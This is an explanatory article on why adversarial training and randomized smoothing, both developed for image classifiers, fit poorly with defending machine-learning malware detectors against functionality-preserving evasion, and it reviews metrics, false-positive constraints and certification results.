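# Why adversarial training and randomized smoothing fit poorly to attacks that must keep a program working

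## How machine learning detects malware and what evading it means

Malware detection is the task of deciding whether a file, an app or a stream of network traffic is malicious. Antivirus products long relied on signatures, hand-written rules that each match a small family of known malware. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017) explained in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE* that millions of new malware samples appear every day, and that a signature usually misses a new program even when that program does the same things as an old one. A security classifier, a model that learns from labelled examples to sort files, apps or traffic into malicious and benign, can flag a program that no analyst has seen.

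A malware author may be able to fool a machine learning detector by altering a malicious program until the model labels it benign, while keeping the program working as before. The two best-known defences against altered inputs come from image recognition. Adversarial training generates attacks against a model as it learns and trains the model on them. Randomized smoothing classifies many randomly altered copies of an input and takes the majority vote, which makes it possible to prove that the label is stable. Both were designed for attackers who make small changes to a picture, whereas a malware author may change much of a file as long as the program still runs.

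### Judging a file without running it

Static detection means classifying a file without running it. Anderson and Roth (2018) point out in *EMBER* that the problem is undecidable in general (no procedure gives the right answer for every possible program), but that static detection is still useful because it can stop a malicious file before it runs. Dynamic analysis instead runs the program in a controlled environment and records what it does. This takes far more computing power, and as Raff and colleagues note, some malware detects that it is being observed and acts harmlessly until the observation ends.

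Static classifiers take one of two kinds of input. The first is the raw bytes of the file. MalConv, a neural network built by Raff and colleagues, reads a Windows executable as a sequence of around two million bytes, each with a value from 0 to 255. These values serve more as labels than as quantities. Byte 100 is no closer in meaning to byte 101 than to byte 7, because a byte's meaning depends on whether it belongs to machine code, text or the program's icon. MalConv therefore first replaces each byte with a short learned vector of numbers, called an embedding. Next, 128 filters pass over the file in windows of 500 bytes, and the network keeps only each filter's strongest response. The last layers use those responses to classify the file. Keeping only the strongest response makes position irrelevant, which suits Windows executables because their parts can appear in almost any order. Deeper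 networks, with up to 13 convolutional layers, performed worse.

Raw-byte detection has since moved to transformers, the architecture behind language models. *Bytes to Threats* (2026) is a recent example. MalConv still matters because much of the research on evasion targets it.

The second kind of input is a list of computed features. EMBER is a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows files, together with code that turns any such file into 2,351 numbers. Some come from parsing the file and describe its size, header fields, imported and exported functions, and sections. Others are counts that don't depend on the format, such as how often each byte value occurs or how many web addresses appear. Anderson and Roth trained a baseline model of 100 small decision trees on these numbers. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the current version of the dataset, covers 3.2 million files in six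 formats and uses 2,568 numbers per file.

DREBIN does the same job for Android. Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues (2014), in *Drebin*, extract eight sets of text strings from an app's code and from its manifest, the file in which every Android app declares what it needs. The strings name things like requested permissions, calls to sensitive system functions, and network addresses. Their collection of apps contained roughly 545,000 different strings, so each app becomes a vector of 545,000 entries, with a 1 for every string present and a 0 for every string absent. A linear model then gives each string *s* a weight *w*ₛ and adds up the weights of the strings found in app *x*:

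f(x) = Σ *w*ₛ, summed over every string *s* in *x*

The app counts as malicious if its score f(x) exceeds a threshold *t*. Suppose the weights are 0.8 for asking permission to send text messages, 0.3 for requiring telephone hardware and −0.4 for containing a certain harmless-looking component. An app with all three features scores 0.7, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would flag it.

In both EMBER and DREBIN, the model receives only the vector, not the program. The set of possible vectors (the feature space) differs from the set of working programs (the problem space).

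### Why detectors must keep false alarms rare

A detector gives each file a score, and whoever deploys it chooses the threshold above which a file counts as malicious. The true positive rate is the share of malicious files that the detector flags, and the false positive rate is the share of benign files that it flags. Raising the threshold lowers both, as *ML-Based Behavioral Malware Detection Is Far From a Solved Problem* (2024) explains, so a true positive rate means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

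Benign files vastly outnumber malicious ones, so even a low false positive rate can produce many false alarms. Nguyen, Raff and colleagues (2021), in *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints*, cite a ratio of about 80 to 1 on a typical network and report that production systems aim for a false positive rate of 0.1% at most and preferably 0.001% or less. On a network with 80,000 benign files and 1,000 malicious ones, a detector that catches 94% of malware at a 1% false positive rate would raise 940 correct alarms and 800 false ones, so nearly half of its alarms would be false. Raising the detection threshold until only 80 benign files score above it lowers the false positive rate to 0.1%. If 930 malicious files still score above the threshold, the detector has a **true positive rate of 93% at 0.1% false positives**, and only 80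 of its 1,010 alarms are false.

Even a few false alarms can cause serious problems if they fall on important files. *Getting Passive Aggressive About False Positives* (2020) describes 58 benign documents, mostly from two commercial financial tools, that a deployed detector of malicious macros kept flagging through several versions of the model. Customers considered the files mission-critical. Raising the threshold enough to clear them would have made the detector label almost every file benign.

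| Detector | Input | Model | Malware caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalConv, as retrained by Anderson and Roth | Raw bytes | Convolutional neural network | 92.2% at 0.1% false positives |
| EMBER baseline (Anderson and Roth) | 2,351 numbers | Decision trees | 93.0% at 0.1% false positives |
| EMBER2024 baseline (Joyce and colleagues) | 2,568 numbers | Decision trees | 94.5% at 1% false positives |
| DREBIN (Arp and colleagues) | About 545,000 yes/no entries | Linear model | 94% at 1% false positives |

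Only the first two rows can be compared directly, since they share test files and a false positive rate. The files were also fairly easy to classify, because Anderson and Roth labelled a file malicious only if more than 40 antivirus vendors had already done so. Published rates in general call for caution, because Nguyen and colleagues found that earlier studies had either picked the threshold on the test files or not said how they picked it. A real deployment has to fix the threshold beforehand, on separate validation data. When they did this, they found that earlier estimates of the true positive rate could be off by 35% or more in relative terms.

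How good a defence looks depends on the measure researchers use. In *Adversarial Training for Raw-Binary Malware Classifiers*, Lucas, Pai and colleagues (2023) tested a published defence that hides a random 25% of a program's executable bytes from the model. It cut the success rate of one attack from 86% to 65%. But it also cut the true positive rate at 0.1% false positives, which they call a standard metric, from 96% to 56%, so the protected model missed nearly half of the unaltered malware.

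### What counts as evasion

An evasion attack changes the input to a trained model to change the model's output. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's terminology for the field, defines an adversarial example as a modified sample that makes a deployed model misclassify or misbehave. Altered malware must also still do what the original program did. Lucas and colleagues observe that changing even one byte without regard to the others would probably make the whole file useless. An edit that keeps a program's behaviour intact is called a functionality-preserving change.

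How much the attacker knows makes a large difference. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model, including its architecture and training data. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about how the model works and can at most submit files and see its answers. Many attackers fall in between, such as one who knows which features the model uses but not the values it has learned. Vassilev and colleagues concede that the white-box assumption is very strong, but researchers use it because a defence that holds against a fully informed attacker should also hold against a less informed one.

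Real attackers often use cruder methods. Vassilev and colleagues recount a study of a commercial detector of phishing webpages, in which researchers examined 4,600 samples that the system had marked as uncertain and found 100 adversarial examples. The attackers had made these by cropping, masking or blurring images, not by running optimization algorithms against the model. Malware classifiers have real weaknesses too. Researchers found a way to evade a commercial product from the security company Cylance that worked across many files, but Vassilev and colleagues class that case as a demonstration rather than an attack in the wild.

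The **attack success rate** is the share of attacked malicious samples that a detector labels benign. **Robust accuracy** is the share of test samples that it still labels correctly after the attack. Suppose a detector catches 930 of 1,000 malicious files, and an attacker then alters those 930 and gets 744 of them past it. The attack success rate is 744/930, or 80%. The detector still catches 186 of the original 1,000, so its robust accuracy on malware is 18.6%.

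An attack success rate depends on which files are counted. Lucas and colleagues attacked only files that met the technical requirements of their attacks and that an ordinary MalConv model already flagged with high confidence. In their test set, 8,576 of 13,906 malicious files qualified. This choice is sensible because files the detector already misses need no disguise, but the resulting rate applies only to the selected files, not to malware in general.

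### Attacks that fail and attacks that cannot succeed

A model has empirical robustness if the attacks researchers have tried against it mostly fail. This is useful evidence, but its strength depends on how hard they tried. *RS-Del* (Huang, Marchant and colleagues, 2023) notes that other researchers had defeated six of nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference, months before it took place. Another thirteen defences were defeated soon after. Vassilev and colleagues therefore ask for tests with adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

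Certified robustness replaces the trial with a proof. Huang and colleagues define a robustness certificate for a classifier *f* and an input *x* as a guarantee that

f(x) = f(x′) for every x′ in N(x)

where N(x) is a stated neighbourhood of *x*, such as every file that at most *r* byte edits can produce from it. The distance *r* is then the certified radius. No attack that stays inside the neighbourhood can change the label, including attacks that nobody has invented yet. Certified accuracy at radius *r* is the share of test samples that the model both labels correctly and certifies out to at least that distance.

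Adversarial training gives empirical robustness, while randomized smoothing can give certified robustness. The certificates from randomized smoothing hold with a stated high probability, not certainty, because the method estimates the vote from a sample of random copies. If the sample is inconclusive, the method gives no answer. The greater limitation is that a certificate covers only a limited neighbourhood of changes. A certificate for 100 changed bytes gives no guarantee against an attacker who adds 10,000, which may take very little effort. The absence of a certificate also does not show that an attack exists.

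### A one-sided threat

Malware attackers nearly always want a malicious file to be labeled benign, whereas defenders in image recognition usually worry about every possible mistake. Few people gain by disguising harmless software as malware. It does happen, but mainly by means other than evasion, such as tampering with the training data. Vassilev and colleagues describe a 2008 attack on spam filters that added spam full of ordinary words to the training data, so that the filter began to block legitimate mail.

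Defenders can take advantage of this asymmetry. Huang and colleagues let the defender set separate decision thresholds for the two classes, which trades protection of benign files for protection of malicious ones. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) goes further and certifies only one class. In its malware experiment, one model decides between "clean" and "malware" and a second names the type of malware. The certificates cover only the "malware" verdicts, since those are the ones an attacker wants to overturn. A detector that called every file malicious would be perfectly robust by this measure but useless, because it would also flag every benign file. This is one more reason to read any robustness figure alongside a false positive rate.

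### One layer among several

Serious antivirus products combine static classifiers with other defences. Microsoft's documentation for Defender Antivirus lists lightweight models that classify a file within milliseconds, along with behaviour monitoring, memory scanning, emulation, reputation checks, expert-written rules, and a sandbox that runs suspicious files under observation. Lucas and colleagues point out that an attacker has to get past each of these components, with static analysis often the first.

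Layered detection also misses some malware. Joyce and colleagues collected 6,315 malicious files that none of the roughly 70 antivirus products on the scanning service VirusTotal detected at first, though those products combine signatures, heuristics and machine learning. The EMBER2024 baseline also did worse on these files. Its area under the precision-recall curve, which reaches 1 when every malicious file ranks above every benign one, was 0.997 on the ordinary test set and 0.572 on this one. Part of the drop occurred because malicious files made up a smaller share of this test set, which lowers the score. But that smaller share cannot explain the whole drop, since the baseline scored 0.899 on malware from families absent from its training data, in a test where malicious files were even scarcer.

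## Adversarial training and its search inside a norm ball

Adversarial training requires first deciding which altered inputs an attack may use. In image recognition, these are usually all images that differ from the original by no more than a fixed amount.

### Measuring the size of a change

An image classifier receives a picture as a list of numbers, one for each colour channel of each pixel, usually scaled to run from 0 to 1. The difference between an altered picture and the original is also a list of numbers, and a norm turns that list into a single size. Take the change (3, 0, −4):

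- The l0 norm is the number of entries that are not zero, here 2. (Strictly speaking it is not a norm, because doubling a change does not double it.)
- The l1 norm is the sum of the absolute values, here 7.
- The l2 norm is the ordinary straight-line length, here √(9 + 0 + 16) = 5.
- The l-infinity norm is the largest absolute value, here 4.

A norm ball of radius ε around an input *x* contains every input whose difference from *x* has a norm of at most ε. Under the l-infinity norm, the ball is a box, because each number can change by up to ε independently of the others. The most studied case is an l-infinity ball of radius 8/255 on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes. Image files store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can change by up to 8 levels, or about 3% of the range.

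The choice of norm determines which changes the ball allows. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and an attacker can shift all of them by 8/255 and stay inside the l-infinity ball. Turning a single black pixel white changes only three numbers but puts the image far outside the ball, because the l-infinity norm of that change is 1. Yet the two changes have almost the same l2 norm, 1.74 and 1.73.

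Adversarial training uses a norm ball because a small enough change leaves a picture looking the same. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, chose the set of allowed changes to capture this visual similarity. If a photograph of a horse still looks like the same horse, its correct label is still "horse", and any other answer from the model is a mistake. This only works for small radii. Mądry and colleagues point out that an attacker allowed to change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into uniform grey.

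Even a perturbation within a radius of 8/255 can change an image's correct label. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) asked people to look at attacked images that had fooled their best model. From this small study, they estimated that the original label no longer fit roughly 10% of attacked images.

### Training against the worst case

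Ordinary training adjusts a model's parameters to make its average loss small. The loss is a number that is high when the model gives the correct label a low probability. Mądry and colleagues instead minimize the average of the worst loss that an attacker could cause:

min over θ of E [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label, δ is the change the attacker adds, and S is the set of allowed changes, such as all those with an l-infinity norm of at most 8/255. L is the loss of the model with parameters θ. The inner maximum is the attack, which holds the model fixed and searches for the allowed change that causes the highest loss on one image. E averages these worst losses over the data, and the outer minimum is the training, which searches for the parameters that minimize this average. Keeping *y* fixed inside the maximum assumes that no allowed change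 alters the correct label.

If the worst loss on an image were small enough, no change in S could fool the model on that image. But training only approximates this worst loss by running an attack, and a better attack might find a change that this one missed, so the resulting robustness is only empirical.

### Projected gradient descent

The standard way to approximate the maximum is projected gradient descent. (It climbs the loss, which is the same as descending the negative of the loss.) For each training image, it works as follows:

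1. Start from a random point inside the ball around the image.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. This gives one number per colour value, which is positive if raising that value would raise the loss and negative if it would lower it.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α, up where the gradient is positive and down where it is negative.
4. Project the result back into the ball, which means replacing it with the nearest point that the ball contains.
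5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a set number of times, then update the model's weights to reduce the loss on the final image.

In symbols, with Π for the projection, steps 2 to 4 are

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Suppose an image has only three values, (0.50, 0.20, 0.90), the radius is 0.03 and the step is 0.02. The random start is (0.52, 0.19, 0.90), and the gradient there is (1.7, −0.4, 0.2). Its signs are plus, minus and plus, so the step leads to (0.54, 0.17, 0.92). The ball limits the first value to between 0.47 and 0.53, the second to between 0.17 and 0.23, and the third to between 0.87 and 0.93. Only the first value is out of range, so projection reduces it to 0.53, giving (0.53, 0.17, 0.92). The step ignores the sizes of the gradient's entries because an l-infinity ball limits each value separately, so the attacker can move every value by the full step without reducing how far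 the others can move.

The fast gradient sign method, an older attack that needs less computation, takes one large step. Mądry and colleagues found that at large radii, networks trained on it learned to handle its narrow range of altered images but had no robustness to projected gradient descent. More steps require more computation. Ten steps are common on CIFAR-10, and Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that an iteration of adversarial training takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

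There is no proof that the search comes close to the true maximum, but Mądry and colleagues offer some evidence that it does. They restarted it from 100,000 random points around each of several images, and the final losses clustered tightly with no outliers. They conjectured that a model that resists this attack will resist any attack that relies on gradients.

Theory and experiment also support the weight update. Danskin's theorem implies that following the ordinary training gradient at a true maximum of the inner problem also lowers the worst-case loss. Neural networks do not quite meet the theorem's conditions, because their loss has kinks and the attack finds only approximate maxima, but the loss on attacked images still fell steadily during training. The network also has to be large enough, because small networks trained this way assigned every image to the same class.

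### What the search needs

The procedure depends on four properties of the problem:

- **Continuous inputs.** A colour value can move from 0.52 to 0.54, and everything in between is also a valid image.
- **A usable gradient.** The gradient describes the loss very close to the current point, so it has to remain a fair guide over the length of a step.
- **A cheap projection.** For the l-infinity ball, the computer only has to clip each number to its allowed range.
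- **A constant label.** Every point in the ball must deserve the same label as the original, or training will teach the model wrong answers.

Some of these properties fail even for images under an l0 limit, which lets an attacker change a few pixels by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) gives two reasons. First, the allowed set is not convex, because the midpoint between a change to one pixel and a change to another alters both pixels and may break the limit. Second, a full change to one pixel is large, so the gradient may predict its effect badly. In tests on nine robust CIFAR-10 models, the correlation between the predicted and actual effect of changing one more pixel was only 0.10 to 0.28. Programs fit the procedure even less well, because changing a byte is also a large step and may leave a file that no longer runs.

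### Results on images

The first results were a clear advance. On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Mądry and colleagues allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. An ordinary network classified 99.2% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 6.4% after the one-step attack. Their adversarially trained network classified 98.8% of unaltered images correctly, and 89.3% under the strongest attack they tried.

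CIFAR-10 was harder. With a radius of 8/255, the adversarially trained network classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design trained normally. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of projected gradient descent and 45.8% under twenty. The paper called this robustness "still far from satisfactory".

Researchers now compare models on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that tests each one with AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks. The CIFAR-10 record at the same radius is 75.28%. *MeanSparse* (Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues, 2024) reached it by suppressing small variations in the internal features of an adversarially trained model that had scored 73.71%. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) still lists the resulting model first among 98, whose average is 53.44%. But the newest model on the leaderboard dates from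 2024, so there may be stronger ones that nobody has submitted.

Robust models are still less accurate than ordinary ones on unaltered images. The record model classifies 93.6% of them correctly, compared with 99.5% for the best ordinary model. Part of that gap comes from differences in design, but when Bunzel compared robust models with ordinary ones of the same or a similar architecture, the robust models were still 7.6 points less accurate on average. Such a loss would be a serious problem for a malware detector, because its false alarms must be rare.

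Larger models and more data are unlikely to close the remaining gap. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a model on 300 million synthetic images and reached 74% robust accuracy. Extrapolating from many training runs, they predict that robust accuracy will level off near 90%, about the same as their estimate of human performance on attacked images. Reaching that level with current methods would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. They conclude that attacks should be redefined to include only images that still fit their label.

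### Training against one norm protects poorly against another

These figures apply to one kind of change. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, trained separate MNIST models against l-infinity, l1 and l2 attacks and tested each against all three. The table shows the share of test images that each model still classified correctly.

| Trained against | l-infinity attack (radius 0.3) | l1 attack (radius 10) | l2 attack (radius 2) |
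|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0% | 12.4% | 8.5% |
| l-infinity | 91.1% | 12.1% | 11.3% |
| l1 | 0.0% | 78.5% | 50.6% |
| l2 | 0.4% | 68.0% | 71.8% |
| Worst of the three for each image | 71.7% | 62.6% | 56.0% |

A model trained against l-infinity changes did no better against l1 changes than a model with no defence. Protection carried over to a fair degree between l1 and l2. Results on CIFAR-10 were similar but less extreme. A model trained against l-infinity changes kept 71.0% accuracy under an l-infinity attack and 16.4% under an l1 attack, while a model trained against l1 changes kept 66.2% under an l1 attack and 53.4% under an l-infinity attack.

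These results conflict with an earlier report by Mądry and colleagues that their MNIST model, trained only against l-infinity changes, also resisted sizeable l2 changes. Tramèr and Boneh trace such apparent resistance to gradient masking, in which damaging changes exist but the model's gradients don't lead attacks to them. Their own l-infinity model had learned to ignore pixel values below a threshold. Most pixels in MNIST are black, and a change of 0.3 cannot lift them over the threshold. A larger change to a few pixels can, but gradient-based attacks miss it because the gradient below the threshold is zero. Attacks that use no gradients avoided this problem and broke the model.

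Tramèr and Boneh also prove that the conflict between norms is unavoidable in one simple setting. The data have one strong feature, which is usually +1 for one class and −1 for the other, and 10,000 weak features, each of which is shifted towards the correct class by only 0.02 amid much larger random noise. The sum of the weak features averages +200 or −200, depending on the class, and has the correct sign about 98% of the time. An l-infinity attacker who shifts every feature by 0.04 reverses that average but hardly affects the strong feature. An l1 attacker with a total budget of 2 can flip the strong feature but can change the sum by at most 2. A model that relies on either kind of feature is therefore vulnerable to one of the attackers. No classifier can average better than 50% accuracy across the two attacks, which is no better than always naming the same class. Real data are far more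 complicated, so the proof shows only that such a conflict can arise.

Training against several norms at once gives broader but weaker protection. The model in the last row of the table was trained on whichever of the three attacks did most damage to each image. It is weaker against each attack than the model that specialized in that attack, and only 52.4% of images survived all three. *Robust CurveMoE* (2026), which combines several specialized networks, improved on two earlier methods but still classified only 18.23% of images correctly under all of l1, l2 and l-infinity attacks on CIFAR-100, a version of the dataset with 100 classes. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, warn that a model robust to small changes spread across an image may be much weaker against large changes to a few pixels, which existing benchmarks do not cover. They also found that 17 CIFAR-10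 defences moved by at least five places in the ranking when they varied the radius under the l2 norm.

Some harmless-looking changes do not fit in any small ball. Rotating a photograph by a few degrees preserves its content but changes nearly every pixel, much as a functionality-preserving change can rewrite a large part of a file. Tramèr and Boneh tested rotations of up to 30 degrees combined with shifts of up to three pixels. A CIFAR-10 model with 71.0% accuracy under l-infinity attacks had 8.9% under these, only slightly above the 5.9% of an undefended model. Training on both kinds of change raised accuracy to 65.7% whichever kind the attacker chose. But accuracy dropped to 56.0% when the attacker combined a smaller rotation with less l-infinity noise.

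## Randomized smoothing with Gaussian noise

Randomized smoothing gives a guarantee against every change up to a certain size, which adversarial training cannot. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) worked out the standard version for images, which uses Gaussian noise. Most other certification methods must analyse a network's internals, and in 2019 none could handle networks large enough for ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 classes. Smoothing needs only the network's outputs, so it works with a network of any size or design.

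### A vote over noisy copies

The method starts from any classifier *f*, called the base classifier. To classify an image *x*, it makes many copies of *x*, adds fresh random noise to every colour value of each copy, runs *f* on all of them and returns the most common label. This procedure is itself a classifier, the smoothed classifier *g*:

g(x) = the label c with the highest probability P( f(x + ε) = c ), where ε ~ N(0, σ²I)

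The expression N(0, σ²I) means that each entry of the noise ε is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The defender chooses σ once and uses it for all images. Noise with σ = 0.25 typically shifts each colour value by about a quarter of its full range.

This noise is far larger than the changes it protects against. An ImageNet picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 colour values, so noise with a σ of 0.25 has an l2 norm of about 97, while the attacker's change may have one of 0.5. The noisy copies of the altered picture therefore look much like those of the original, and the votes of *f* cannot differ much between the two.

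Lecuyer and colleagues had already proposed smoothing as a provable defence and used it to train the first certified classifier for ImageNet. Their formula and a later improvement by Li and colleagues both guaranteed a smaller radius than the votes justify. Cohen and colleagues found the largest radius that the votes justify.

### The certified radius

Suppose that *f* gives a noisy copy of *x* the label A with probability pA, and that the runner-up label has probability pB. The theorem says that *g* returns A for every image x + δ for which the l2 norm of δ is less than

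R = (σ/2) · ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB) )

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1) falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.99) is about 2.33, because 99% of draws fall below 2.33. Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33.

With σ = 0.5, pA = 0.99 and pB = 0.01, the radius is 0.25 × (2.33 + 2.33), or about 1.16. Cohen and colleagues note that a perturbation with an l2 norm of 1.0 can change one pixel by 255 levels, or 1,000 pixels by 8 levels each. At the same σ, the certified radius falls to 0.42 for a vote of 80% to 20%, and to 0.13 for a vote of 60% to 40%.

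The theorem holds for any base classifier. It also holds if pA is only a lower bound on the leading label's probability and pB only an upper bound on the runner-up's. This matters in practice because nobody can compute the exact probabilities for a neural network.

### Why the worst case has a flat boundary

The proof is easiest to follow with two labels. For a fixed change δ, we consider every base classifier that would give A a share pA of the votes at *x*, and find the one that gives A the fewest votes at *x* + δ. If A still wins at *x* + δ with that classifier, it wins there with all the others, including the real one.

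Points far from *x* in the direction of δ are more likely to arise as noisy copies of x + δ than of *x*. A classifier that gives those points the other label therefore takes many votes from A at x + δ but few at *x*. Cohen and colleagues use a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result about statistical tests, to show that the worst classifier does this. It divides the space of images into two half-spaces with a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, and gives the near side the label A and the far side the other label.

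Only the distance along δ now matters. The boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(pA) away from *x*, so the share of votes that A keeps at x + δ is

Φ( Φ⁻¹(pA) − ‖δ‖₂/σ )

where ‖δ‖₂ is the l2 norm of the change. In the example above, A starts with 99% of the votes. In the worst case it keeps 91% after a change of norm 0.5, 63% after a change of norm 1.0, and 50% after a change of norm 1.16, which is the certified radius. With more than two labels, a second half-space bounds how many votes the runner-up can gain, which produces the full formula.

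R is the largest l2 radius that the votes at *x* alone can certify, because for any larger change, some base classifier has the same votes at *x* but a smoothed label that changes. A particular network may still be more robust than its certificate. Cohen and colleagues construct a classifier whose smoothed version returns the same label for every input, even though the theorem certifies only a tiny radius around one of them. For a linear classifier with two labels, the certified radius equals the true distance to the decision boundary.

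### Computing a certificate

Since the exact vote is out of reach, the certification procedure estimates it from samples:

1. Classify a small number of noisy copies, usually 100, and take the most common label as the candidate.
2. Classify a much larger number of new copies, usually 100,000, and count the votes for the candidate.
3. From that count, compute a lower confidence bound L on the candidate's true probability. Cohen and colleagues choose L so that it exceeds the true probability at most 0.1% of the time.
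4. If L is 1/2 or less, abstain. Otherwise return the candidate and the radius R = σΦ⁻¹(L).

The two samples serve separate purposes because a label may lead in a sample partly by luck, and counting the same votes again would make the bound too optimistic. The formula in step 4 is simpler than the theorem's because it assumes that all the remaining votes go to the runner-up. Cohen and colleagues found that this assumption is usually close to the truth.

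Suppose σ is 0.5 and the candidate receives 99,000 of 100,000 votes. Then L is about 0.989, and the certified radius is just under 1.15, compared with the 1.16 that an exact probability of 0.99 would give. With 99 votes out of 100, L drops to about 0.911 and the radius to 0.67. A candidate with 50,400 of 100,000 votes gets no certificate, because L is just below 1/2.

Certification is slow. Cohen and colleagues needed 110 seconds on one graphics card to certify each ImageNet picture, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 pictures takes over 1,500 GPU-hours. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports that tight bounds still typically require 10,000 to 100,000 runs of the network per input. Returning a label without a radius is much faster. With 100 noisy copies of each picture, Cohen and colleagues needed 0.15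 seconds per picture, and the classifier was correct on 65% of pictures and abstained on 12%. Even that is slower than antivirus models that classify a file within milliseconds.

### How sampling limits the radius

In the theorem, the radius grows without limit as pA approaches 1. A finite sample can never show that pA is that close to 1. If all *n* copies receive the same label, the lower bound is L = α^(1/n), where α is the accepted chance of error, so the largest radius that the procedure can ever return is

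R = σΦ⁻¹( α^(1/n) )

The table evaluates this formula for α = 0.001.

| Noisy copies | Largest possible radius | With σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.46σ | 1.23 |
| 10,000 | 3.20σ | 1.60 |
| 100,000 | 3.81σ | 1.91 |
| 1,000,000 | 4.35σ | 2.17 |

Multiplying the computation by 1,000 less than doubles the certified radius. The limit applies even to a classifier that gives every input the same label, so no change can fool it. To certify much larger changes, a defender has to use more noise.

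### Training on noisy inputs

The theorem holds for any base classifier, but the certificates are useless unless the base classifier recognizes noisy images. An ordinary network has not been trained on them. In high dimensions, almost all Gaussian noise lies far from its centre, so noisy photographs barely overlap with the clean training images. Lin and colleagues show that certified accuracy drops sharply on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet when the base classifier is trained only on clean images.

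Cohen and colleagues therefore add Gaussian noise to the training images, with the same σ as for the vote. Training with a different σ lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise did more harm than too much. Unlike adversarial training, this method uses random noise and does not search for the worst case. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) combines the two by training networks on attacks against the smoothed classifier, which raised certified accuracy on ImageNet from 49% to 56% at a radius of 0.5.

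Another option is to remove the noise before classification. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) puts a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove noise, in front of an ordinary classifier. The pair counts as a single base classifier, so the theorem still applies, and neither part needs new training. However, the cleaned picture can differ from the original because the diffusion model misjudges some of the noise. Hedayatnia, Tavassolipour and colleagues (2025) found in *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* that these differences grow with σ. They search for noise that the diffusion model handles badly, using a method much like projected gradient descent, and train the classifier on the results.

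### Trading accuracy for radius

More noise allows larger certificates but destroys more of the picture. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' results on 500 ImageNet pictures, with 100,000 noisy copies of each. The radius 0 column shows ordinary accuracy on unaltered pictures, and the other columns show certified accuracy.

| σ | Radius 0 | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 1.5 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
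|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

The zeros come from the sampling limit, which caps the radius at 0.95 when σ = 0.25, however robust the classifier is. Raising σ to 1.00 makes a radius of 3.0 possible but lowers ordinary accuracy by 23 points. No single σ is best at every radius, so the defender has to decide in advance how large a change to guard against. Published results often use the best σ for each radius, so a single row of figures may describe several classifiers.

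### Progress on ImageNet

Certified accuracy at a radius of 0.5 has risen a good deal since 2019.

| Method | Unaltered pictures | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues (2019) | 67% | 49% | 37% |
| Carlini and colleagues (2022) | 82.8% | 71.1% | 54.3% |
| Lei and colleagues (2025) | 77.4% | 64.0% | 51.2% |
| Hedayatnia and colleagues (2025) | 79% | 74% | 64% |

The 74% is the highest of these figures, but it rests on only 100 pictures, compared with 1,000 for Carlini and colleagues, so its three-point lead at radius 0.5 could easily be chance. The methods also used different classifiers. Carlini and colleagues used one that labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet pictures correctly. Lei, Berner and colleagues (2025) repeated Carlini and colleagues' method with a smaller classifier that scores 81.35%, and certified accuracy at radius 0.5 was only 61% (*Robust Representation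 Consistency Model via Contrastive Denoising*). Much of the progress therefore comes from better image recognition in general.

Lei and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce computation. They train one network to produce similar internal features for a picture at neighbouring noise levels, so that it needs no separate step to remove the noise. A small version took 6 seconds per picture, using 10,000 noisy copies of each, and certified 62.6% of pictures at radius 0.5. The diffusion method took almost four minutes per picture with the same number of copies.

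### What a certificate covers

If the procedure returns label A and radius R for an image *x*, then with at least 99.9% confidence the smoothed classifier returns A for every image whose l2 distance from *x* is below R.

The certified label may be stable but still wrong. A change larger than the certified radius may or may not alter the label. Cohen and colleagues attacked a smoothed ImageNet classifier with such changes and succeeded on some images but not others.

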